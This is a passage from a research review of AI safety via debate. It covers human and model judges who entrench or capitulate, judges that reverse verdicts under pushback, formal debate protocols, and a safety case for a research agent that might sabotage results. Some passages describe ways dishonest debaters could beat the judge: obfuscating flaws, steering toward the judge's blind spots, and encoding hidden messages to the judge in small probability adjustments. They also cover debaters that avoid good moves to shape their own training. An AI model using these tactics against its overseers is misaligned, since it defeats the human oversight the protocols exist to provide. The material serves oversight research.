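Carro and colleagues recorded judges' answers before and after a debate, for 507 people and more than 75,000 judgements by language models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government funded research into such flights and then gave up on them as unviable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides in three short speeches each, without knowing what the judge believed.

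Each person first chose which of two general statements was true, such as that someone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft or that no one had. About half chose the false one. Everyone then answered the specific question, read the debate and answered the question again. In consultancy, one copy of Claude argued for one of the specific statements, which could be true or false, and answered the judge's questions.

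| Format | People | Right before | Right after | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |

Consultancy changed more answers than debate did, but at nearly the same rate whether the answers had been right or wrong. After debate, people corrected 35% of their wrong answers and gave up only 11% of their right ones. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale after consultancy and from 58 to 68 after debate.

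The debate group's improvement doesn't look like the result of guessing. The group started below 50%, so guessing again would also have raised its accuracy, but people would then have given up right answers as often as they corrected wrong ones, and they gave them up less often. The difference between formats is less certain, because with groups this small, chance could easily produce a gap in final accuracy like the one between 57.6% and 48.8%.

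After debate, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people who began with the false general belief, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those who began with the true one. Neither change was significant by itself. The first group improved a lot but was still wrong more often than right.

After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people a different question on the same subject. 58.4% answered correctly, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand. The researchers read this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but 58.4% isn't distinguishable from guessing.

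People's verdicts depend partly on how a case is presented. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that changes in presentation shifted the verdicts of 369 participants by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

### Sceptics and believers in the mainstream view

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judge factual claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with access to reference sources, and the judges could ask questions. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

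Both groups gained about 7 points from debate. In consultancy, the sceptics improved from 59.3% to 64.3%, while the mainstream group fell from 63.4% to 55.9%. But the difference between the groups was not statistically significant in an analysis that accounted for each person judging many claims.

The two groups in Rahman and colleagues' experiment began with almost the same accuracy on the specific claims, so their general outlook can't have misled them much. In Carro and colleagues' debate group, the false general belief was associated with a starting accuracy 42 points lower. Rahman and colleagues show that debate can help people with different outlooks, but their experiment is a weaker test of whether debate can overturn a mistaken belief.

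Their consultancies also show how much an unopposed speaker can sway people. When the consultant contradicted the judge, 75% of judges switched to the consultant's answer if it was right, and 51% did so if it was wrong. Judges could therefore distinguish a good case from a bad one to some extent. Their final probabilities had a Brier score of 0.335 after consultancy, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. After debate, the score was 0.231.

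### Model judges relying on what they know

Carro and colleagues conclude that weaker AI models do not correct their judgements through debate as people do, but their results are more mixed. The table covers five commercial models that judged the debates with no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
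| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 2 of 168 | 13 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0 of 184 | 6 of 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 11 of 180 | 10 of 16 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 11 of 171 | 8 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 17 of 162 | 5 of 28 |

Only GPT-5.2's change was significant. Together, the five models corrected 42 of their 115 wrong answers (37%) and gave up 41 of their 865 right ones (5%). The people in the debate condition corrected 35% and gave up 11%. The models therefore corrected their mistakes about as readily as people did, and their accuracy stayed at 88% because they had few mistakes to correct. By Lee's rule from the discussion of capitulation, the break-even point at these rates is 0.365/(0.365 + 0.047), or about 89%, almost exactly their starting accuracy.

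A model that started at 41% might not gain as much as people did, because the few questions that a well-informed model gets wrong may be unusual. The models also differed a good deal. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned right answers more than three times as often as it corrected wrong ones.

The three small open models did worse. Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B fell by 10 to 12 points, though only Gemma's fall was significant. They did worse largely because they favoured whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second. The verdict of such a judge depends on the order of the speeches rather than on its own belief or on anyone's pressure, so the judge is neither entrenched nor capitulating.

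Small models can still judge better after debate than after consultancy. In Rahman and colleagues' study, where the debaters cited sources, Qwen2.5-7B was right 70.7% of the time after debate, 19 percentage points more than after consultancy. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. This would also explain why debate helped in the earlier experiments where only the debaters had read the story.

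### Debates that made mistaken judges more mistaken

Because the commercial models could already answer most of the questions correctly, Carro and colleagues gave judges a general belief, true or false, in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). They formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and each copy read the debate alone before any discussion. Accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.1% among judges given the true belief and fell from 10.9% to 3.9% among those given the false one.

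Both groups moved further towards the belief they started with, which is the pattern of entrenchment. Bayes' rule shows why this is suspicious. In terms of odds,

odds after the debate = odds before × P(debate | true) / P(debate | false)

Two judges who interpret the speeches in the same way should use the same likelihood ratio, so the debate should move them in the same direction. If the ratio favours the true answer by 2 to 1, a judge who gives that answer a 90% probability should go up to 95%, and a judge who gives it 10% should go up to 18%. Here, one group became more confident in the true answer and the other became less confident.

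Judges with different general beliefs may have reason to interpret the same speech differently. A judge that is certain no supersonic aircraft has ever flown will distrust a debater who brings up Concorde. The judge may be updating soundly from a false starting belief, but the debate still leaves it more confident in the wrong side.

Other models did not all behave this way. Among single judges assigned the false belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, but GPT-4o's rose from 17.7% to 26.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy hardly changed. Across seven set-ups with several judges, all 14 average shifts were towards the assigned belief, though only four remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The judges' stated confidence fell by 3 to 5 points in these set-ups, so they became entrenched in their answers without the rise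 in confidence found in debaters.

### Whether an assigned belief is a belief

A judge assigned a belief in a system prompt may be following an instruction rather than holding the belief. Carro and colleagues prompted the judge to answer authentically from an assigned point of view, but also to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that these instructions can conflict, and that some of the results may reflect how the models handled the conflict.

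The size of the prompt's effect supports this objection. Before the debate, Claude Sonnet 4, as a single judge, was right 85% of the time with no assigned belief and 13% of the time with a false one. The model presumably still had the knowledge and was role-playing.

Debate may then have helped the judge play the part better. The researchers required each debater to connect its specific statement to the matching general belief. Before the debate, a judge told that reliable supersonic aircraft didn't exist might still choose the true statement about the 1970s because it hadn't noticed the conflict, which the debaters then pointed out. This could explain the fall from 10.9% to 3.9% without any bias in how the judge weighed evidence.

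Carro and colleagues also tried to induce beliefs without instructions. They held some of the three small models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) within a range typical of a persona likely to hold the belief. Used alone, the method barely produced the false belief in Llama and Qwen, which still chose the true statement about two-thirds of the time. Debate then made the judges with the true belief less accurate, so the two groups did not diverge as Claude's had. But this is a poor test, because the method largely failed to produce the false belief in two of the models and all three were very sensitive to the order of the arguments.

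The results are therefore weak evidence that model judges resist changing their own beliefs. The five commercial models corrected more than a third of their own mistakes when nobody had told them what to think. But judges in real use also follow instructions, such as a marking scheme or a safety policy. If those instructions contain a false assumption, a debate might increase that assumption's influence on the verdict.

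Assigning a judge an outlook doesn't always make it less accurate. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges personas based on the backgrounds and COVID-19 opinions of their human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. The assigned opinions probably did little to determine the judges' verdicts on specific claims, just as the participants' own opinions had not determined theirs.

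### Panels that vote and panels that talk

Using several judges should help if they make different mistakes. When three judges are each right with probability p, independently of one another, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges err independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, so voting is less accurate than relying on a single judge.

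Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their human judges into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. The majority answer was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised the final figure to 65.3%. Discussion did not improve accuracy further. In the groups that talked, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

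Discussion among panels of three Claude judges reversed much of the debate's effect on them. Accuracy fell from 97.1% to 84.7% among those with the true belief and rose from 3.9% to 15.3% among those with the false belief. This was mostly conformity, as judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, these rates were 53.8% and 5.1%.

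Minority judges who were right gave way more often than those who were wrong, unless the panel mixed different models.

| Panel, with no need to agree | Right minority judges who gave way | Wrong minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

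In panels of three copies of the same model, the difference between right and wrong judges could be due to chance. Mixing models had a clear effect in panels of seven but not in panels of three. In the mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in mixed panels also had different demographic personas, which may explain part of the benefit.

A judge that gives way in a discussion may be responding to the other judges' arguments rather than capitulating. But two more copies of the same model, reading the same transcript, add little independent evidence. A judge that yields to them resembles the participants in Choi and colleagues' model, which count answers and ignore the arguments for them. Different models are less likely to share a mistake, so their agreement deserves more weight.

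The overall accuracy of the Claude panels is weak evidence about voting in general. Half the panels had a majority that held the false belief, so following the majority would be right about half the time. Voting reached 53.8% with three judges and 56.3% with seven, a difference that chance could explain. Requiring agreement reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, but the researchers counted the 4.1% of panels that didn't agree as wrong, which may account for much of the fall. The design does confirm that a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the judges share.

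### Judges that check what the critic tells them

The judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy in the three pairings where Elasky and colleagues' critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The score averages the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

The judges in those pairings also checked the critic's claims. The researchers reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had worked through the problem for itself.

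| Debater and judge | Debate helped | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Yes | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | No | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | No | 67% | 53% |

In the last two pairings, the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. It tended to summarise the critic's disagreement and treat it as evidence, when it should have tested whether the critic was right. Debate can therefore make a judge less careful by giving it a critic to rely on.

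Five pairings can't show how much checking matters by itself, because both conditions failed in the same two cases. Where the critic knew no more than the judge, even careful checking would have added little. A judge may also list the evidence without using it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes model judges that wrote down evidence for and against a claim but still gave a one-sided verdict, although the rules allowed a verdict that favoured neither side.

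Extra rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only the opening speeches reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. If one critique settles the verdict, it matters less that debaters grow overconfident in later rounds. But neither debater could change position, so the judge never heard one concede the whole question, which might have been the most useful thing to hear. The experiment also measured only verdicts, so rebuttals might still be useful in training.

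### Verdicts reversed under pushback

Nobody challenged these judges after they gave their verdicts. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested whether verdicts survive an objection. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged questions such as whether a response was unsafe or whether an AI had written a passage. They then faced up to ten turns of objections. The judges reversed 25% to 71% of their verdicts when the objections were scripted, and 62% to 91% when another model tailored the objections to the conversation. Trivial changes, such as repeating the question or reordering the arguments, altered only 2% to 9% of verdicts.

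The two ranges for objections run from the lowest to the highest task average across the nine judges, while the range for trivial changes runs from the steadiest judge to the least steady. The 25% to 71% range is for the most effective script on tasks with a yes-or-no verdict. Across all scripts and tasks, the averages ran from 2% to 71%. The researchers also chose borderline cases. On an ordinary sample from one of the safety tests, scripted objections reversed 5 to 13 percentage points fewer verdicts, but the persuading model still reversed 70%.

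Between 56% and 63% of the judges' reversals under scripted objections went from right to wrong, as did 70% of those the persuading model produced. If a judge is right 60% of the time and reverses yes-or-no verdicts without regard to the truth, 60% of its reversals will be from right to wrong, so these figures don't necessarily mean that pushback steers judges towards error. They do show that the judges weren't using the objections to find their own mistakes.

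Reasoning may help judges keep their verdicts under pressure. The three judges that ran with a reasoning mode on kept 79% to 81% of their verdicts on average across all the kinds of pressure, while the other six kept 42% to 70%. Most of these models come from different companies, so something else could explain the gap, but Grok 4.1 kept 81% with reasoning and 65% without.

In an experiment on two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, being challenged seemed to affect the judges' decisions more than the content of the challenge did. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) asked the models to choose the better of two responses, then argued for the one the models had rejected. The judges reversed 49% of their decisions, and 64% of the reversals were harmful. In a second test, the researchers chose which response to argue for without regard to the judge's decision. The judges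 changed 19% of their decisions but showed no overall movement towards the response the challenger favoured. This is close to pure capitulation, since the challenge led to changes without persuading the judges.

In both studies the judge faced a challenger with no opponent, which is closer to consultancy than to debate, where the other side can point out that an objection is empty. The risk is greater if the judge reveals its opinion during the debate, because the losing debater then knows what to argue against. *Jagged Judges* has no human comparison, and people aren't obviously steadier. In Carro and colleagues' consultancies, 34 of 80 people changed their answer after hearing one unopposed speaker.

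The best predictor of which verdicts would change after an objection was how evenly the nine judges had split beforehand. A vote among different models can therefore help identify verdicts that are likely to change, even when it doesn't make the panel more accurate.

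## What the formal guarantees assume, and which failure breaks them

Computer scientists have proved theorems about when debate leads to the right verdict. Each theorem depends on assumptions about how the debaters play and how the judge answers. Entrenchment and capitulation can violate some of these assumptions but not others.

The guarantees have two parts, completeness and soundness. Suppose Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Completeness means that if the claim is true, Alice has a strategy that wins no matter what Bob does. Soundness means that if the claim is false, Bob has a strategy that wins no matter what Alice does. Each part requires one debater to play well, but not the other.

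In these theorems, a "dishonest" debater is one defending a false claim, whether it is lying or entrenched in a sincere mistake.

### Flaws that nobody can find

The theorem in Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal concerns a judge who can carry out only short calculations. One debater, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and the other, Bob, picks one he says is false. They repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to check. If both debaters play perfectly, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation takes.

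Perfect play is a demanding premise because Bob has to know which of Alice's smaller claims is false. The theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always work this out, but real debaters can't always do so.

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the failure now called the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two primes. A quick test shows that she is wrong, but no known method finds the factors in a reasonable time. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. She and her opponent, Bob, both know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither can tell which. Bob has to guess which range to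 dispute, Alice divides that range, and he has to guess again. He will almost certainly end up disputing a range that contains no factor.

Bob should stay nearly certain that Alice is wrong throughout this exchange, even though he can't answer any of her points. Someone who read only the transcript might think he was entrenched. But if he concluded from his failure to find a mistake that there was none, he would give up a correct position. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation also arose naturally in earlier experiments, so debaters don't need to be mathematicians to think of it.

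### Writing everything out, or estimating the odds

In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed one solution, called doubly-efficient debate. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob looks for a bad step, and the judge examines only the step Bob disputes. Bob can now find the flaw with ordinary computing power, because Alice has left nothing out. The drawback is how much Alice has to write. To defend a large piece of software, for example, she would have to document how every part works in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

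*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out the version of this protocol for judges whose answers vary. At each step, Alice states the probability of a particular result, and Bob either accepts it or uses his only objection, which stops the debate. The judge then samples that step many times and rules for Bob if Alice's probability was wrong by more than a fixed margin, and for Alice otherwise. If the claim is true, Alice has a strategy that wins at least two-thirds of the time against any opponent.

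In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, Alice can again leave most of her argument unwritten. She splits her claim into a few smaller ones, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. She picks an estimate she thinks is wrong and states whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that smaller claim, and the judge decides the claim reached at the last level. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named the right direction and loses if she named the wrong one.

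This removes the advantage of hiding a flaw. Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can give each part a 90% chance of being true and still maintain that exactly one is false, which makes the whole claim false. Alice gains from the split only if she can find a part for which 90% is wrong.

Completeness holds here if Alice knows the answer to every smaller claim and her argument is stable, meaning small errors in the parts can't easily overturn the whole. If she has only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects it, so instability makes debate less useful but doesn't let false claims through. Stability is hard to define correctly. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem caused by defining stability with the wrong kind of probability.

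Soundness guarantees that for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob can limit her winnings, but it may be a different Bob for each strategy. The proof constructs this Bob by querying a fixed copy of Alice many times and adjusting his estimates until she can't tell them from the truth. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so Bob may do badly on a particular one.

His task also requires a lot of computation. The bound on it includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts Alice splits each claim into. With ten parts, this factor is about a billion, so the protocol is practical only if she keeps the number of parts small.

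### A random check that catches one lie in four

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol in which Bob doesn't have to adapt to Alice. Their *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* supplied the earlier example of an AI agent doing social science. Suppose the agent's paper relies on a statistical assumption, and everyone agrees to accept it if a majority of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. The debate then goes as follows.

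1. Alice claims that the assumption holds and marks 66 of the 99 papers as correct and supportive. If her own marks didn't add up to a majority, she would lose immediately.
2. Bob works out how easily errors in her marks could overturn the result. If her argument is too sensitive to such errors, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws one of the 66 papers at random. The debate moves to whether that paper is correct and supportive, and Alice breaks this smaller claim down in the same way.
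4. After a fixed number of levels, the judge decides the claim that remains. Alice wins if the judge's answer matches hers.

If the majority claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 marks are wrong. A random draw lands on a wrong one with probability 17/66, or about one in four. In fractions, Alice claims two-thirds and the truth is at most a half, so she must have invented at least a sixth of the total:

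(2/3 − 1/2) / (2/3) = 1/4

If Alice had marked only 50 papers, one wrong mark would be enough to make a false majority, and a random draw would find it one time in 50. Bob may therefore reject arguments that are too sensitive. The argument about prime numbers is also too sensitive, because a single range containing a factor overturns it, so Bob can defeat it without finding the factor.

Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with ρ. Bob gives each of Alice's answers a weight, so that any set of errors large enough to overturn her claim has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest combined weight of all her answers that meets this condition. With 66 papers marked, overturning the majority takes 17 errors, so each paper needs a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or just under 4. With 50 marked, a single error overturns it, so each paper needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. If Alice has made enough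 errors to overturn her claim and Bob draws an answer at random in proportion to the weights, he picks a wrong one with probability at least 1/ρ.

A false claim therefore leads to a false smaller claim at least one time in ρ, and the same applies at the next level. Over d levels, Alice loses with probability at least

(1/ρ)ᵈ

With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/64. One run is a weak test, but the chance that a false claim survives n runs is at most (63/64)ⁿ, which falls to 5% after about 190 runs. The judge answers one question per run, so about 190 questions in total. Checking everything would take 970,299 questions if Alice used 99 papers or their equivalent at every level.

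Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn how the judge decides only by asking the judge questions. Such a protocol needs at least 58 questions to be right 95% of the time on an argument with this sensitivity at every level.

On every individual question, honest play is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the other does. Alice needs to know the right answers, but Bob only has to understand the structure of her argument well enough to work out the weights.

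### Debaters who never yield and debaters who fold

A dishonest debater who never concedes does not break any of these theorems, because soundness covers every strategy Alice might use. Growing surer of winning during the debate also makes no difference in Li and colleagues' protocol, because nobody asks how confident she is.

Completeness, however, does not cover an honest debater who abandons her true answers. It guarantees only that Alice can win with a particular strategy, which includes standing by those answers.

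A model can make this mistake in Li and colleagues' protocol. Bob draws a paper at random and asks Alice to defend it, which is equivalent to asking "Are you sure?" Because the draw is random, it gives her no reason to doubt her answer. If a model playing Alice takes the challenge as a sign of error and changes its answer, it contradicts what it said at the level above and immediately loses under the rules.

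They also penalise a justified change of mind. Suppose the majority claim is true, but Alice has marked one bad paper as good. If Bob draws it, she loses whether she admits the error or defends it, even though the other 65 papers would still make a majority. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that she answers every smaller claim correctly.

Bob's capitulation has a milder effect. The protocol has no step at which he can concede, but a version run with language models might let him drop a line of attack when Alice insists. Suppose he wrongly gives up 20% of the time at each level. The chance of catching a lie at one level falls from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and over three levels it falls from 1/64 to 1/125. Catching 95% of false claims then takes about 373 runs instead of 190. If Bob gave up 60% of the time, the rate at which Tran's small model abandoned its right answers, about 3,000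 runs would be needed.

These figures assume that Bob's lapses are independent from one run to the next. If he always gives up on the same fifth of claims, perhaps because Alice has a persuasive reply to any question about them, he never catches those, however many runs there are. The simplest remedy is to have an ordinary computer program, instead of Bob, calculate the weights and make the draw.

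Doubly-efficient debate is less robust to missed objections within a single run. If Alice's argument contains one false step, Bob has one chance to object to it. If he lets the step pass 20% of the time, 20% of such arguments get through, although a few independent runs would catch most of them.

### A critic who has to adapt

Rigidity in Bob does the most harm in prover-estimator debate, where his winning reply depends on how Alice plays. He replies with probabilities, so the protocol in effect tests his calibration, and Alice, his opponent, sets the test.

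Return to the false claim with ten parts, one of which is false. Suppose the debate has reached the last level, where the judge decides the part that Alice has picked. Bob's estimate of 90% is correct on average, and Alice gains nothing by calling it too high. But if Bob is entrenched and puts every part at 99%, she can call his estimate too high each time. She loses 0.01 on the nine true parts and gains 0.99 on the false one, so her average gain is

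0.9 × (−0.01) + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.09

Bob is no safer if he overreacts to Alice's objections. If they lower his estimate to 70%, she can call it too low and gain 0.20 on average. In both cases, she gains without any idea which part is false.

With a stability figure of 4 and three levels, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of at least 1/4⁴, or about 0.004. A dishonest Alice facing a badly calibrated Bob could get many times that. Training might correct Bob, but Alice also changes during training, so estimates that suited an earlier version of her may no longer be accurate. Li and colleagues argue that training is more stable when honest play is dominant, because each debater's best strategy then stays the same.

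An entrenched Bob in their own protocol does no damage as long as he follows the draw, because the weights are the same whether he is certain that Alice is lying or certain that she isn't.

### A judge who is no longer an oracle

All these theorems model the judge as an oracle, a device that answers each question put to it. In some versions the answer can be random, but its probabilities depend only on the question, not on who asked, how often, or how firmly.

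A judge who gives way to insistence doesn't fit this description, because the same question gets different answers depending on what the debaters said about it. The proofs therefore don't apply to such a judge. The reversals in *Jagged Judges* are examples, as is Kenton and colleagues' finding, in their mathematics experiments, that the critic easily swayed a deliberately weakened judge.

An entrenched judge is easier to fit into the theorems. If it gives the same answer about supersonic aircraft whatever anyone argues, it is an oracle in the mathematical sense. Completeness and soundness still hold, but "true" now means "true according to this judge", so the debate will correctly and efficiently work out what follows from the judge's answers, including the mistaken ones.

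Even a small rate of random error matters once the protocol combines many runs. Li and colleagues write that repeating the debate catches any incorrect answer, which implies that one loss is enough to reject a claim. With their oracle, this rule never rejects an honest Alice's claim, because she never loses a run. They give no rule for a judge who sometimes errs.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that the judge wrongly upholds an objection to a true claim in 1% of runs. The chance that a true claim loses at least one of 190 runs is

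1 − 0.99¹⁹⁰ = 0.85

The procedure that catches 95% of false claims would then reject 85% of true ones. For comparison, the five commercial models in Carro and colleagues' debates gave up 5% of their right answers. The table shows the same rule applied to each participant's errors, assuming the errors are independent.

| How often the error happens | Bob gives up at a level: runs needed to catch 95% of false claims | Alice gives up at a level: true claims rejected in 190 runs | Judge wrongly upholds an objection in a run: true claims rejected in 190 runs |
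|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 190 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 191 | 43% | 17% |
| 1% | 196 | 99.7% | 85% |
| 5% | 222 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 373 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Capitulation by the critic slows the protocol, but if an honest defender capitulates even rarely, the protocol rejects most true claims. Alice does worse than the judge at the same error rate because she has three chances per run to make a mistake.

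A more tolerant rule would help with random errors. If the judge errs 1% of the time in both directions, a true claim loses 1% of runs and a false one loses at least 2.5%. Rejecting a claim only after 14 losses in a little over 800 runs would separate the two about 95% of the time. But whoever sets the threshold has to know the judge's error rate, and a debater who can raise that rate by insisting can get a true claim rejected.

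Even when the verdict is correct, the theorems also don't cover what else the judge comes to believe. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater usually has several ways to win and can choose the one that best serves some other purpose. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice can adjust each of her probabilities slightly without changing it enough for Bob to object successfully. She can use the pattern of adjustments to tell the judge about a matter that isn't under debate, and the amount she reveals can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

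### Where the premises enter a safety case

Buhl and colleagues show how a developer might rely on such theorems. Their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by producing false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper. The argument has four main claims:

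1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither could do noticeably better by playing differently.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers to at most a small share of questions.
3. Continued training while the agent is in use keeps that share small.
4. The setting is one where errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

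A debater that concedes when it could have won undermines the claim that the debaters are at equilibrium, because it would do better by standing firm. Buhl and colleagues suggest a check that might reveal this, in which developers train one debater, Bob, further against a fixed copy of the other, Alice, and see whether her reward falls. The check is meant to catch debaters that deliberately avoid good moves so that training won't reinforce those moves, but it should also expose a Bob that had been conceding too soon. Whether training reaches honest play in the first place is an empirical question, and Buhl and colleagues call the lack of any guarantee a major gap.

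The claim that equilibrium play is mostly correct depends on the judge. Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a hypothetical procedure, M, which explores every argument and counterargument and consults the judge on each line. Their argument requires that debate give nearly the same answers as M and that M's answers be mostly true. If the judge gives way to pressure, debate may not match M, because the verdict then depends on how hard the debaters pushed along the one line of argument they followed. If the judge is entrenched in a false belief, debate still matches M, but M is wrong because it gets the same mistaken judgment each time it consults the judge.

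Buhl and colleagues expect random errors by the judge to cancel out during training and worry only about systematic ones. Systematic errors can come from people, who may be wrong about the facts, or from the model that stands in for the human judge, which may be wrong about what people would decide. Moore and colleagues' simulated people gave in too easily to a naive persuader, which is a small example of the second kind of error.

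The continued training in the third claim guards against failures that appear only in use. Under Buhl and colleagues' plan, every answer the agent gives in use also goes to debate and feeds further training. Some capitulation appears only after many turns of pressure, as GPT-5.6 Terra's did on stereotypes, so short training debates might never reveal it.

For the agent's finished papers, they propose holding the debate n times and using a paper only if it passes every time. This is the same rule that one loss is enough, and it has the same drawback. With a judge who wrongly upholds 1% of objections, only 15% of sound papers would survive 190 debates. For a safety case, rejecting sound papers is the better kind of error because a rejected paper can't do any harm, though the company might be tempted to relax the rule. In training, the same mistakes would penalise the agent for being right.

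Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind yet, and they expect good human input to be among the hardest parts.

### Blind spots and juries

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. Carro and colleagues report that the paper calls urgently for solutions and suggests that juries might help. In a talk on the same problem, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) explains that debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots.

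This is why a low average error rate offers little reassurance. Suppose a judge is consistently wrong about 1% of the 970,299 bottom-level claims in the earlier example, or about 9,700 claims. If the errors were random instead, the judge would have a 1% chance of approving a lie that Bob drew. But Alice designs the argument, and if she can place all her lies among those 9,700 claims, the judge will approve every lie Bob draws, even though he finds them as often as the theorem guarantees. More runs won't help, nor will asking the judge the same question again. The version of doubly-efficient debate for variable judges samples a disputed step many times, which removes random errors but leaves systematic ones.

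A jury can leave a debater fewer judging errors to exploit. By the earlier formula for majority votes, three independent jurors who are each wrong about 10% of questions would together be wrong about only 2.8%. If all three share the same blind spots, the figure stays at 10%, and Voudouris warns that a jury can even amplify an error its members share. Even with independent jurors, a sufficiently capable debater may still find the remaining 2.8% of questions by searching for them. Carro and colleagues' panels are an early test of the proposal, but their debaters weren't trained to exploit the judges, so the results don't show how well a jury would resist debaters that were.

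Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, instead plans for errors by letting the opponent rewrite a small fraction, ε, of the judge's answers. An argument then wins only if it survives the most damaging changes. The majority of 66 papers would survive 16 reversed answers, while a majority of 50 wouldn't survive one. Stable arguments therefore offer some protection against a biased judge as well as hidden flaws, but only if the rules let Alice lose an individual paper without losing the debate.

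In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone would decide what ε should be. Measurements of judges under pressure make this harder to answer, because a judge's error rate can depend on how long the losing side keeps objecting.

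## What training to win does to concession

The theorems describe debaters that already play well. Developers have to train real ones, and the reward they choose affects whether a debater ever admits its opponent is right.

### Why conceding never pays better

Under the 1 − r reward in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a critic that helps a correct solution win all eight of the judge's votes gets 0. If it objects instead and sways one vote, it gets 1/8. If the objection sways no votes, the critic still gets 0, so it loses nothing by objecting.

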